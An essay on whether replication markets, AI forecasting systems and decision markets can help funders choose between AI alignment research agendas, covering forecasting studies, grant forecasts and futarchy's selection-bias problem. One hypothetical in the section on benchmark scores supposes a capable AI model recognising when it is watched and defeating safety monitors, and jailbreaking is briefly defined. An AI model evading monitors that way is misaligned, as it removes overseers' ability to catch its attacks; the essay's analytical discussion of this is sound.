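Researchers can often tell which published findings will replicate, and both markets and surveys can collect these judgments. Making them doesn't seem to require much specialist expertise. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), groups of experienced forecasters classified 61% of the tested claims correctly and groups of beginners 69%. The comparison is based on 29 replications, according to the Stockholm School of Economics, so it is weak evidence that beginners predict better, but there is no sign that experience helped. Both groups were also less accurate than most replication forecasters, perhaps because research on the pandemic was so new.

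Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020) describes an experiment by Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers in which people without scientific training also predicted replications with some success. In the NGS2 survey, forecasters who rated their expertise more highly were no more accurate. Part of the skill may be noticing that a result is surprising and the evidence for it is weak, which an intelligent outsider can do. It would be much harder for an outsider to judge whether a proof technique in infra-Bayesianism is likely to generalise.

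SCORE's forecasters also predicted replication rates for whole disciplines, which is a little closer to comparing research agendas. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020), participants expected economics to have the highest rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42%. Abatayo and colleagues later estimated 43% for economics, the lowest of any discipline, and 63% for education, the highest. These estimates rest on only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, so the true order is uncertain. But they don't support the forecasters' ranking, even though the forecasters could judge individual findings fairly well.

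### From findings to agendas

Forecasts about agendas have to look much further ahead than forecasts about replications. NGS2's markets paid out within a year, while tailcalled's questions took four years to resolve. There is some evidence that forecasts can be accurate over longer periods. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years, which found that forecasts were well calibrated overall. But the study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, and good calibration doesn't show that the forecasters could rank a few agendas.

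A statistical test gives each replication a yes-or-no outcome, and the team fixes the test and the plan before trading starts. People can still reasonably disagree about whether a finding replicated, as SCORE's 13 measures show. Questions about agendas are even harder to settle, so some of the disagreement between forecasters will be about how to interpret the question rather than about the research, and a low score would not show which kind of disagreement it reflects.

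Published findings in social science also have a convenient base rate of about one half, which leaves plenty of room for forecasters to improve on a constant answer. Agendas probably succeed much less often. They resemble hypotheses that nobody has tested yet, and from their market prices Dreber and colleagues estimated that a typical hypothesis in psychology had only a 9% chance of being true before the original study. A significant result makes a large difference. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result raises that 9% to

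(0.09 × 0.8) / (0.09 × 0.8 + 0.91 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

Replication forecasters start from this second figure, after a study has filtered out most of the false hypotheses, while a funder choosing between agendas starts from a figure closer to the first.

When few agendas succeed, accuracy is a misleading measure, because answering no every time would usually be right. Researchers' ability to rank outcomes by likelihood would still be valuable if it carried over to agendas. Suppose one agenda in ten succeeds, and the forecasts for successful and unsuccessful agendas each follow a bell curve of the same width. With an AUC of 0.76, about 33% of the agendas ranked in the top tenth would succeed, compared with 10% of agendas overall. With an AUC of 0.60, about 17% would. No one has measured the AUC for alignment agendas, so a funder can't tell which of these to expect.

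Overoptimism would also do more damage in forecasts about agendas than in forecasts about replications. Markets overestimated the success rate by about 14 percentage points in the four early projects and by 31 in NGS2, where success was rarer. An error of 14 points matters little for a finding with a 50% chance of replicating, but it would make an agenda with a 10% chance of success look more than twice as likely to succeed. The organiser of a replication market can correct for the bias because earlier projects show how large it tends to be, but nobody has a comparable record for agendas.

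Building such a record would take many questions of the same kind. It takes about 35 questions to tell a forecaster who is right 73% of the time from one who is guessing, if yes and no are equally likely. A funder might find 35 alignment agendas to ask about, but if one in ten succeeds, only three or four would be successes, too few to tell a good ranking from luck. Questions about agendas would also differ from one another more than questions about replications do. Traders who have learned to distrust small samples in psychology can apply that lesson to the next paper, but experience with AI control may not help them much in judging the prospects of shard theory.

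The biggest obstacle is probably that an agenda has no completed study to read. Replication forecasters see the original result, the sample size and the p-value, and the p-value alone would have matched the markets' accuracy in the early projects. NGS2's traders had detailed plans but no earlier result, and they did much worse. The plans for an alignment agenda are usually vaguer, and the key experiments may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. These differences make the 73% a poor estimate of how often forecasts about agendas would be right, though such forecasts could still be useful.

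Replication markets are easier to apply to an agenda's existing results. Liu and colleagues proposed using them for AI research and distinguished three levels of test: rerunning the original code, trying the method on different data, and checking the main claim with both a new implementation and new data. Forecasts would be most useful for the third, which takes the most work. Such forecasts could help answer Wentworth's question about which recent interpretability papers would still look correct in a year or two. A funder could ask forecasters about fifty papers from several agendas, then pay independent teams to replicate ten of them chosen at random.

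The funder would have to pay for the replications, because researchers get little credit for them. Zimmer reports that a journal rejected a failed replication of an AI paper by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute for lack of novelty. A funder could use such a market to spot an agenda that rests on fragile results, and low prices have so far been more reliable than high ones. The market couldn't show whether the solid results matter for alignment, which Wentworth also wanted to know.

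## AI systems that forecast research results

A funder who wanted five forecasts on each of fifty agendas would need 250 in total, and new ones whenever the research progressed. Few researchers would give up that much time, and few traders bet on such obscure questions. AI systems could make these forecasts instead, because each extra question costs so little. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes making forecasts about AI safety proposals for about a dollar each.

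AI systems could also trade in markets that people ignore. In the earlier example of a four-year market, the sponsor had to set *b* at about $35,000 to repay a trader for 20 hours of reading. If a bot's research cost $1, a *b* of about $18 would be enough, and the sponsor would risk only about $12. But the bot would need information that the price didn't already reflect, and adding more bots doesn't guarantee that. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points per question.

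### How good general AI forecasters are

The ten professionals in that summer contest beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The gap had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points a year before that. Professionals still took the top four places on the leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in the previous season.

In the spring contest, the professionals faced the bots that had finished in the top ten, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, whereas a funder would have to choose its bots beforehand. Choosing bots by their results probably overstates their skill, because some of the winners were lucky. The questions also resolved within months. A typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

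ForecastBench, a continuous comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, has produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that it can no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. But the superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. It says in *Not So Fast* that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that the sample is small.

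Alexander thinks the open question is how far this skill extends to less ordinary questions, and two of his examples matter to alignment funders. One is conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if, for example, a grant is made. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The other is AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September. A surprise like that could greatly change the prospects of an agenda that depends on difficult proofs.

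### Predicting which of two ideas works better

General forecasting contests contain few questions about research, but several studies have tested how well AI systems forecast the results of AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on pairs of ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). The system was given descriptions of both ideas and had to predict which would win on more benchmarks. Coefficient Giving helped fund the study.

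Wen and colleagues extracted pairs of ideas and their results from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, since differences in set-up can make results from separate papers incomparable. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have memorised the result.

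The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A system that guessed separately each time would score 25% under this rule, but the score to beat is 50%, which a funder could get by tossing a coin once per pair.

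Papers usually present a new method that does better than older ones, so a system could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system much. The system tended to favour complicated and specialised ideas. The researchers could not rule out other shortcuts, and the system gives no reasons that a funder could check.

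To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 difficult pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have given 27 correct answers. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and received a flat fee, so they had little incentive to think harder. One of the topics was alignment, but it had at most 12 pairs.

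The test closest to a funder's problem used 35 unpublished ideas for better ways of prompting language models. Half came from an AI system and half from researchers. Other researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, and their forecasting system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. They don't report how often the new ideas won, so it isn't clear whether always picking the new idea, or always picking the existing method, would have done as well.

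Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried the same task with much smaller models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, each pair with a winner on one benchmark, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply. It picked the winner in 77.1% of their test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no special training. The trained model did better when the gap between the two ideas' results was larger.

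This 77.1% is weaker evidence of foresight than Wen and colleagues' 77%. Mule and colleagues used different ideas for training and testing but drew both sets from the same years, so the model was not predicting later research from earlier research. The same model scored only 45.7% on 705 pairs they collected from papers published outside NLP since 2024, and 63.4% on Wen and colleagues' test set.

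Another version of the small model did better on these two outside tests, at 49.1% and 67.5%. Mule and colleagues had trained it to explain its answers, but the explanations became shorter and more superficial during training. It would justify a choice by calling one idea more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A grantmaker would learn nothing about the research from such an explanation.

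### Letting a model choose which experiments to run

AI research agents, which write and run their own experiments, can propose far more than they have computing time to run. This is a small version of the funder's problem. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose 15 candidates at each step. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

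The agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each, with a score of 1 matching the best published result. Its average score rose from 0.684 with random choices to 0.711 when the model chose by reading the plans, code and earlier results, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing. Foster and colleagues estimated the highest possible score as 0.748 by running every candidate and keeping the best, without counting the extra time. Choosing with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choices. A funder could similarly pay for short pilots of several agendas before making a large grant, if the agendas can produce useful results that soon.

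Foster and colleagues asked for rankings because language models had been unreliable at forecasting the actual results. Rankings would be enough to shortlist agendas, but not for the funder's formula.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to predict how much experiments would improve on their starting point. They had already run 2,653 experiments in nine research environments, each with its own starting model, method and test. The experiments included changes to how small language models learn from text, how they improve at mathematics or coding afterwards, and how fast a finished model runs.

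Across five environments, the model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the real gains when it had no earlier results to go by. Records of other experiments in the same environment raised this to 0.77. In a separate test on five training set-ups, records from different environments raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. Having records mattered more than the choice of model when 13 language models were tested in one environment, as the worst model with records did slightly better than the best without them.

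Wang and colleagues also let the model choose experiments over eight rounds. The model received sixteen new candidates in each round and picked three to run. By the end, the best improvement it had found was 15.8% larger with records from the same environment than with no records, and 11.6% larger with records from other environments. These figures are averages over five trials in a single environment, and they don't compare the model's choices with a human researcher's.

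Past results can also mislead. One experiment changed Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that looked up the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement. The change instead made performance worse, by about twice the size of the predicted improvement, because the starting model in this environment already used Muon. Claude predicted the decline almost exactly without any records of past experiments. A forecaster that judged an alignment agenda by its resemblance to past successes could make the same mistake if other researchers had already made the easy improvements.

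Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of all experiments, including those that didn't improve anything. A funder could make this a condition of its grants. In one environment, 34 records were enough to raise the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62, so a small archive might help a forecaster choose between experiments within an agenda. An archive of whole agendas, with an outcome for each, would take much longer to build.

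### Machine forecasts of replications

AI systems have done less well at predicting whether social science findings will replicate, although SCORE's human forecasters were reasonably accurate at this. SCORE also funded three machine methods, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. They included markets of trading bots, models based on features of a paper, and programs that analysed the structure of its arguments. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that these systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

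The teams had few replication results to learn from, so they built the systems to predict experts' assessments of each claim. Those assessments had some success at predicting replication, but the systems matched them only modestly. SCORE began in 2019, so the failure of these methods is weak evidence of what the language models of late 2026 could do.

The Center for Open Science followed this with a three-round public competition for automated methods. Teams needed a Brier score below 0.25 to beat an uninformed guess.

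| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the fifth rated highest | Replication rate of the fifth rated lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the lowest fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The results count only each team's best model in each round, so they overstate how well a funder should expect a model chosen in advance to perform. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that even in the second round, the scores for claims that replicated largely overlapped with the scores for claims that failed to replicate, and the models were too confident about the claims that failed.

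In the third round, the models could still rank claims, but their probabilities were less accurate. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams relied too much on earlier results. Claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and a little over half of them replicated. Claims in the third round came from a project on health behaviour, and only 46% replicated. A forecaster that had learned from one alignment agenda might also give less accurate probabilities for the next, and success rates probably vary more between agendas than between these two projects.

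Combining people with machines has had mixed results. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets on 30 SCORE studies, five in each of six fields. Some markets contained only simple trading programs trained on 402 earlier replications. In others, researchers from the field traded alongside the programs for 12 hours, and three fields also had markets for researchers alone. The table shows the average gap between the final price and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant price of 50% would give 0.50.

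| Field | Programs only | Programs and researchers | Researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | – |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | – |
| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets generally matched or beat the programs alone. But averaged over the six fields, the gap was 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.47 for the programs, both only slightly below 0.50. The programs priced every study between 61% and 76%, so they predicted that all 30 would succeed and were right about 17, while the mixed markets were right about 16. With five studies per field, one or two surprising results could reverse most of the comparisons in the table.

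These markets ran in April 2023, and the trading programs were far simpler than current AI forecasters. The markets show that adding machine traders increases trading but doesn't necessarily add information. If the programs keep pushing every price towards the same middling value, a researcher who knows better has to spend money trading against them.

### Eighteen AI safety proposals for $57

FutureSearch has applied an AI forecaster to the kind of choice an alignment funder makes. In August 2026, it published forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals, ranging from technical research to political campaigns, whose applicants sought nearly $16 million in total. The 54 forecasts covered three possible donations to each proposal and cost $57 altogether. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants.

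Every forecast was about adoption by outsiders. FutureSearch asked whether a named outside party would, by the end of 2028, take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work, and it wrote a specific version of this question for each proposal. The table lists seven of these questions. Its last column divides the gain from full funding by the amount requested.

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance at $0 | Chance with full funding | Points gained per $100,000 |
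|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 legislators from outside the US sign its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 2.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, tests or cites its method for verifying how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt Abram Demski's research on tiling agents, which can trust their successors | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 |
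| Transluce | Two AI labs or government institutes document using its tools to evaluate models | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20.0 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |

The $0 forecast assumes this donor gives nothing, although others may still fund the project. The full-funding forecast assumes the donor covers the whole request, and it includes the likely reactions of other funders. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the donation's effect, which corresponds to *p(x + d)* − *p(x)* in the funder's formula. Timaeus has the highest forecast chance of success at $0 in the table, but full funding barely changes that forecast. ControlAI has the largest gain overall, while AI Safety Camp has by far the largest gain per dollar.

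The outcomes differ in value, so these columns don't rank the proposals by worth, as FutureSearch acknowledges. The gains also depend on where the thresholds are set. FutureSearch estimated that ControlAI already had 120 to 130 qualifying signatures, so it needed about four more a month to reach 250. With a threshold of 150, ControlAI might well have succeeded with or without the donation, so the gain could have been close to zero, making the same grant look poor.

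FutureSearch compared its forecaster with an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for three of the proposals. It gave the agent the same outcomes, rules and background. The two made similar forecasts for Transluce if the donor gave nothing, 21% from FutureSearch and 25% from the agent. For ControlAI, the agent forecast 55% and FutureSearch 39%, partly because the agent accepted the campaign's own count of its supporters. The agent also treated an evaluation of the campaign as independent, despite a disclaimer at the top about its authors' links to ControlAI's staff.

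FutureSearch's forecaster and the agent disagreed most, in relative terms, about GPAI Policy Lab, which the forecaster put at 11% and the agent at 28%. The agent had found relevant evidence that the forecaster missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law. The agent's forecast with no donation was higher than FutureSearch's forecast with a $2.47 million donation. The two might still agree on how much the money would help, but FutureSearch reports only the agent's no-donation forecasts for these proposals.

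FutureSearch sells the forecaster, and it chose the proposals, the outcomes and the comparison. It says its system beats all leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but those may have little in common with questions about grants. It checked the most important factual claims for only three of the proposals. It also warns that the forecaster underweights red flags that would matter to a funder but barely affect the chance of a YES.

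None of the forecasts will resolve before the end of 2028 unless an outcome happens early. The 18 forecasts at $0 add up to about six expected successes, too few to measure the system's accuracy precisely. At least 36 of the 54 forecasts will never resolve, since each proposal can receive only one of the three donation amounts. For now, a funder could use the tool to find evidence it had overlooked. This costs about $3 per proposal, so it is worth doing even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

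### From benchmark scores to the worth of an agenda

The AI systems that did best in these studies predicted results within a line of work that already had a fixed measure of success. Wen and colleagues compared two ideas on the same benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues measured each change against a single starting point. A researcher in AI control could use such a forecaster to decide which of two monitors to test next. But a funder choosing between AI control and natural abstractions has no benchmark that applies to both, and supporters of the two agendas may disagree about what is worth measuring.

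Some agendas hardly appear in the data. Wen and colleagues removed papers that were not mainly about experimental results, such as papers that aim to understand or rethink a topic. That filter would exclude much of the work on natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism. Mule and colleagues needed public leaderboards, which exist only where researchers have agreed on a test.

A correct forecast of a benchmark score may also be of little use to a funder. Suppose an AI system correctly forecasts that one monitor will catch 95% of attacks in a standard test and a rival will catch 80%. If a more capable model can recognise when it is being watched, both monitors may still fail in real use. The funder would need a forecast of how well the test represents future systems, and there are no past results from those systems to base it on.

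A funder could instead train a system to predict how experts will judge an agenda's worth. SCORE's machine methods did this for replications, where the experts' judgements could be checked against outcomes. Experts' judgements of alignment agendas would be a less reliable target, because no one has tested ratings like those in O'Brien and colleagues' survey against what the research later achieved.

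## Why a conditional forecast may mislead a funder

A funder wants to know an agenda's chance of success if they make the grant today, but a decision market estimates its chance of success in the cases where they end up making the grant. These two probabilities can be far apart, so even a perfectly accurate forecast can mislead the funder.

### How a decision market works

Coefficient Giving, under its old name, kept notes of a conversation with Robin Hanson about possible uses for decision markets (Open Philanthropy, 2014). In one example, an aid organisation is deciding whether to fund a water purification project or other projects. It would open markets on how much each project would reduce deaths, then use the prices to find the one with the greatest predicted effect.

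A funder with enough money for either Agenda A or Agenda B would go through these steps:

1. It chooses a measure of success, such as a favourable verdict from an outside panel at the end of 2029.
2. It opens a conditional market for each agenda. A contract in A's market pays $1 if the funder backs A and A succeeds.
3. On a set date, it compares the prices and makes a grant, usually to the agenda with the higher price.
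4. It cancels all trades in the other market and refunds the traders.
5. When the panel rules, it pays the holders of winning contracts in the remaining market.

A trader who buys 100 contracts in A at 50 cents and 100 in B at 35 cents pays $85. If the funder picks A, the trader gets back the $35 spent on B, and the contracts in A pay either $100 or nothing in 2029. Hanson calls governing an organisation this way futarchy.

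To also estimate the chance of success without the grant, the funder would need a second market for each agenda, in which bets count only if the funder rejects that agenda.

### A price of 50% for a 26% chance

Suppose a pilot study for Agenda A is under way and has a 40% chance of going well. With the grant, A would have a 50% chance of success after a good pilot and a 10% chance after a bad one. Agenda B would have a 35% chance either way. Traders expect the funder to back A only if the pilot goes well. They would get their money back after a bad pilot, so they can ignore that case and pay up to 50 cents for a contract on A.

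The funder sees prices of 50% and 35% and commits its money to A today, before the pilot has finished. A's chance of success is then

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

which is nine percentage points worse than B's. The traders made no mistake. They priced A's chance of success on the assumption that the funder would wait for the pilot, and the funder didn't wait.

The best plan would be to wait for the pilot, then back A if it goes well and B if it goes badly. This plan has a 41% chance of success (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.35), which beats funding B today unless the delay reduces the value of success by more than about 15%.

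Adding a market on what happens without the grant can make the error worse. Suppose A will succeed half the time after a good pilot and a tenth of the time after a bad one, with or without the grant. If the funder funds A after a good pilot but not after a bad one, the price is 50% in the market that assumes a grant and 10% in the market that assumes none. Using its formula, the funder would estimate the grant's effect at 40 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

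Traders are pricing P(success | grant), but the funder needs P(success | do(grant)), where "do" means that somebody makes the grant regardless of what else is true. The two differ whenever something influences both the grant and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the LessWrong user Anders_H, gives an example with seven equally likely scenarios. The US suffers a nuclear attack in two of them, whoever is president. Hillary Clinton wins in three scenarios and Jeb Bush in the other four, and each group includes one attack. The market would therefore put the chance of an attack at 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush wins. Voters who relied on those prices would choose Bush, even though their choice has no effect on whether an attack happens.

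A funder's private knowledge has the same effect as the pilot. If the funder has read confidential references, traders will infer that any agenda it backs had good ones, and will pay more for every contract conditional on a grant. The better the funder's judgement, the more traders can infer from its decision, and the less their prices show about the effect of the money.

The funder could try to correct for the pilot by opening one market on whether it goes well and a separate conditional market for each result, then combining the prices to get 26%. Anders_H points out that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of such factors. With ten yes-or-no factors, each agenda would need markets for 1,024 combinations. Even with one factor, if the funder would never back A after a bad pilot, it would always cancel the market for that case, so traders would have no reason to price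 it correctly.

### Why traders can lie about the losers

If a funder always backs the agenda with the highest price, it never finds out whether forecasts about the others were right. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show that this can make some choices more valuable than others to a forecaster, who then has a reason to steer the decision. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* adds that a trader loses no money by distorting a market that the organiser later cancels. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) recounts an earlier proof by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm that even a neutral trader who knows everything may profit by getting the worse option chosen.

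Suppose a funder will back whichever of two projects has the higher price and cancel the market on the other. In the market that counts, forecasters earn $1,000 times the amount by which they reduce the squared error of the price. A control project is priced at 80%, which is its true chance of success. A theory project is priced at 20%, but one forecaster knows that its true chance is 60%. If she corrects only that price, the funder backs the control project and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the control project down to 55% and nobody corrects it before the deadline, the funder backs the theory project. She then earns an average of $160 for her correction and loses nothing for the false 55%, because that market is cancelled. The funder ends up with a 60% chance of success instead of 80%.

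Changing how the funder scores forecasts doesn't reliably solve this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains that no scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts when the funder always takes the top option.

### Choosing by a weighted lottery

The known solution is to give every option some chance of selection, and to multiply the payoff by the inverse of that chance. If the funder selects an agenda with probability φ and a forecast about it would earn an average of *s* in an ordinary prediction market, the forecaster now expects

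φ × (1/φ) × *s* = *s*

whatever φ is. She therefore gains nothing by changing which agenda the funder is likely to pick. The lottery can still strongly favour the agenda with the best price.

In the example, the funder might back the higher-priced project with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. If the forecaster is honest, the control project stays on top, and she faces these payments for correcting the price of the theory project:

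| Result | Chance | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The control project wins the draw | 95% | $0 |
| The theory project wins the draw and succeeds | 3% | $9,600 |
| The theory project wins the draw and fails | 2% | −$6,400 |

The average is $160 again. Pushing down the price of the control project would now cost her $62.50 on average, so she does best by being honest. The scaling is essential because, with the lottery alone, she would earn about $8 for being honest and $149 for lying.

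Scaled payoffs also correct the distortion that Agenda A's pilot causes in its price. Suppose the funder backs A with probability 95% after a good pilot and 5% after a bad one. With ordinary refunds and unscaled payoffs, A's price would fall only from 50% to 47%, because most of the bets that aren't refunded would still follow a good pilot. In Wang and Pfeiffer's design, traders get no refund if their agenda loses the draw, but each winning contract pays 1/φ dollars. If the funder uses the φ that applied at the time of the draw, the rare grants after a bad pilot count for twenty times as much, and A's price is the correct 26%.

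The forecaster must be able to cover a loss of $6,400 to earn an average of $160, and the funder's worst-case loss grows in the same way. The sponsor of the earlier four-year market risked about $25,000, but a funder running that market on an agenda with a 5% chance of selection would risk about $500,000. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, suggests insurance that would pass the market creator's risk to a third party, but the funder would have to pay for it.

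The funder must also sometimes back an agenda it expects to do worse. With two agendas 20 points apart, a 5% chance of picking the weaker one lowers the expected outcome by one point. With twenty agendas, giving each of the nineteen weaker ones a 1% chance lowers it by nearly four points if they are on average 20 points worse than the best. Making those chances smaller shrinks this reduction but increases forecasters' payoffs and losses.

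Traders don't need to know φ in advance, but they have to trust that every agenda has a real chance of being picked. A funder that redraws whenever the lottery picks an embarrassing agenda would bring back the incentive to misreport. The guarantee also covers only forecasters who consider one forecast at a time and care only about the payment, so a researcher who wants the grant can still gain by exaggerating.

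### Betting on a proxy

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose avoiding the lottery by having forecasters predict a signal that the funder can check without making any grant, such as the verdict of a private review. The forecasters' pay then doesn't depend on which agenda the funder backs, so the funder can pick the one with the best forecast.

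In the basic version, the funder already has a signal about one option, and the forecasters predict what the signal would be for each option. An alignment funder could commission a confidential review of one agenda and keep the verdict and the choice of agenda secret until the forecasters had submitted their predictions. A funder with no signal could get one from an adviser who receives a share of the eventual benefit. It could also get signals from two reviewers by paying them when they agree, with a penalty for reviewers who would agree regardless of what they had seen.

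A funder has to convert a forecast of a proxy into an estimate of whether the agenda is good. Suppose a review correctly judges whether an agenda is good two times in three, the rate in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations. A forecaster who is certain that the agenda is good should give a favourable review a 67% chance, and one who is certain that it is bad should give it 33%. Forecasts therefore span only about a third of the probability scale, so a five-point error in the forecast becomes a 15-point error in the funder's estimate.

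In the simulations, software agents learned to combine their information almost as well as a statistical model that had all of it. But Wang and Pfeiffer assumed that the signals were independent given the option's quality. Alignment reviewers read the same papers and often know one another, so forecasters might earn more by predicting the reviewers' shared prejudices than by studying the agenda. The method works better when the proxy is a fact about the research, such as whether an independent team can reproduce a pilot's main result.

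If one well-informed adviser is enough, the funder can ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that suitable payments can get a single expert to recommend the option the decision maker would most prefer. However, relying on one expert means giving up the combined knowledge of many people, which is the main reason to run a market.

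### The futarchy dispute

Hanson listed "decision selection bias" as a problem in *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made a broader criticism in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Dynomight's joking example is that traders would bet that the blog's readers are unusually charming, even though reading it wouldn't make anyone charming.

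In June 2025 Dynomight called this futarchy's "fundamental flaw" and illustrated it with a thought experiment about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Each coin has a conditional market, and the organiser will flip the coin with the higher price. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran the experiment, with coin B's type due to be revealed 24 hours before the markets closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B's price rose to about 90%, even though everyone knew that coin A was the better bet at that point.

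Traders had good reason to pay so much. If B proved to be the heads coin, its price would go to the top and they would win. If it proved to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. If traders allow for a chance α that the organiser flips the wrong coin in either case, B is worth

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

which is 100% when α is zero and about 90% when α is 14%. For a funder, coin B is like an agenda that could turn out brilliant or worthless. Its price will be too high if the answer may arrive before the grant.

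In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that such prices are badly biased, but argued that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. A funder can avoid this by announcing the decision just before making it and by letting people with inside information trade. In Bailey's market, the prices were right by the time it closed.

Dynomight then described a version in which the organiser can end up flipping the worse coin. Each day there is a one-in-thirty chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Before the truth is out, traders should pay about 74 cents for coin B, so if the market closes first, the organiser flips B even though it is the worse coin. In response, Hanson proposed adding a third option, waiting, and running a new set of markets just before each possible decision.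 In the Agenda A example, prices of 26% for A now, 35% for B now and 41% for waiting would lead the funder to the right choice.

Hanson also considers the problem rare. His blog post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a company whose share prices wrongly favour keeping its chief executive, because the board will decide with exact knowledge that traders lack. Most of the post's other diagrams, which vary the relationship between the two possible share values, show little distortion, but they don't establish how often funders learn something important between a forecast and a grant. The Manifold newsletter likewise calls the coin market an artificial case, but pilots, site visits and references give funders new information all the time.

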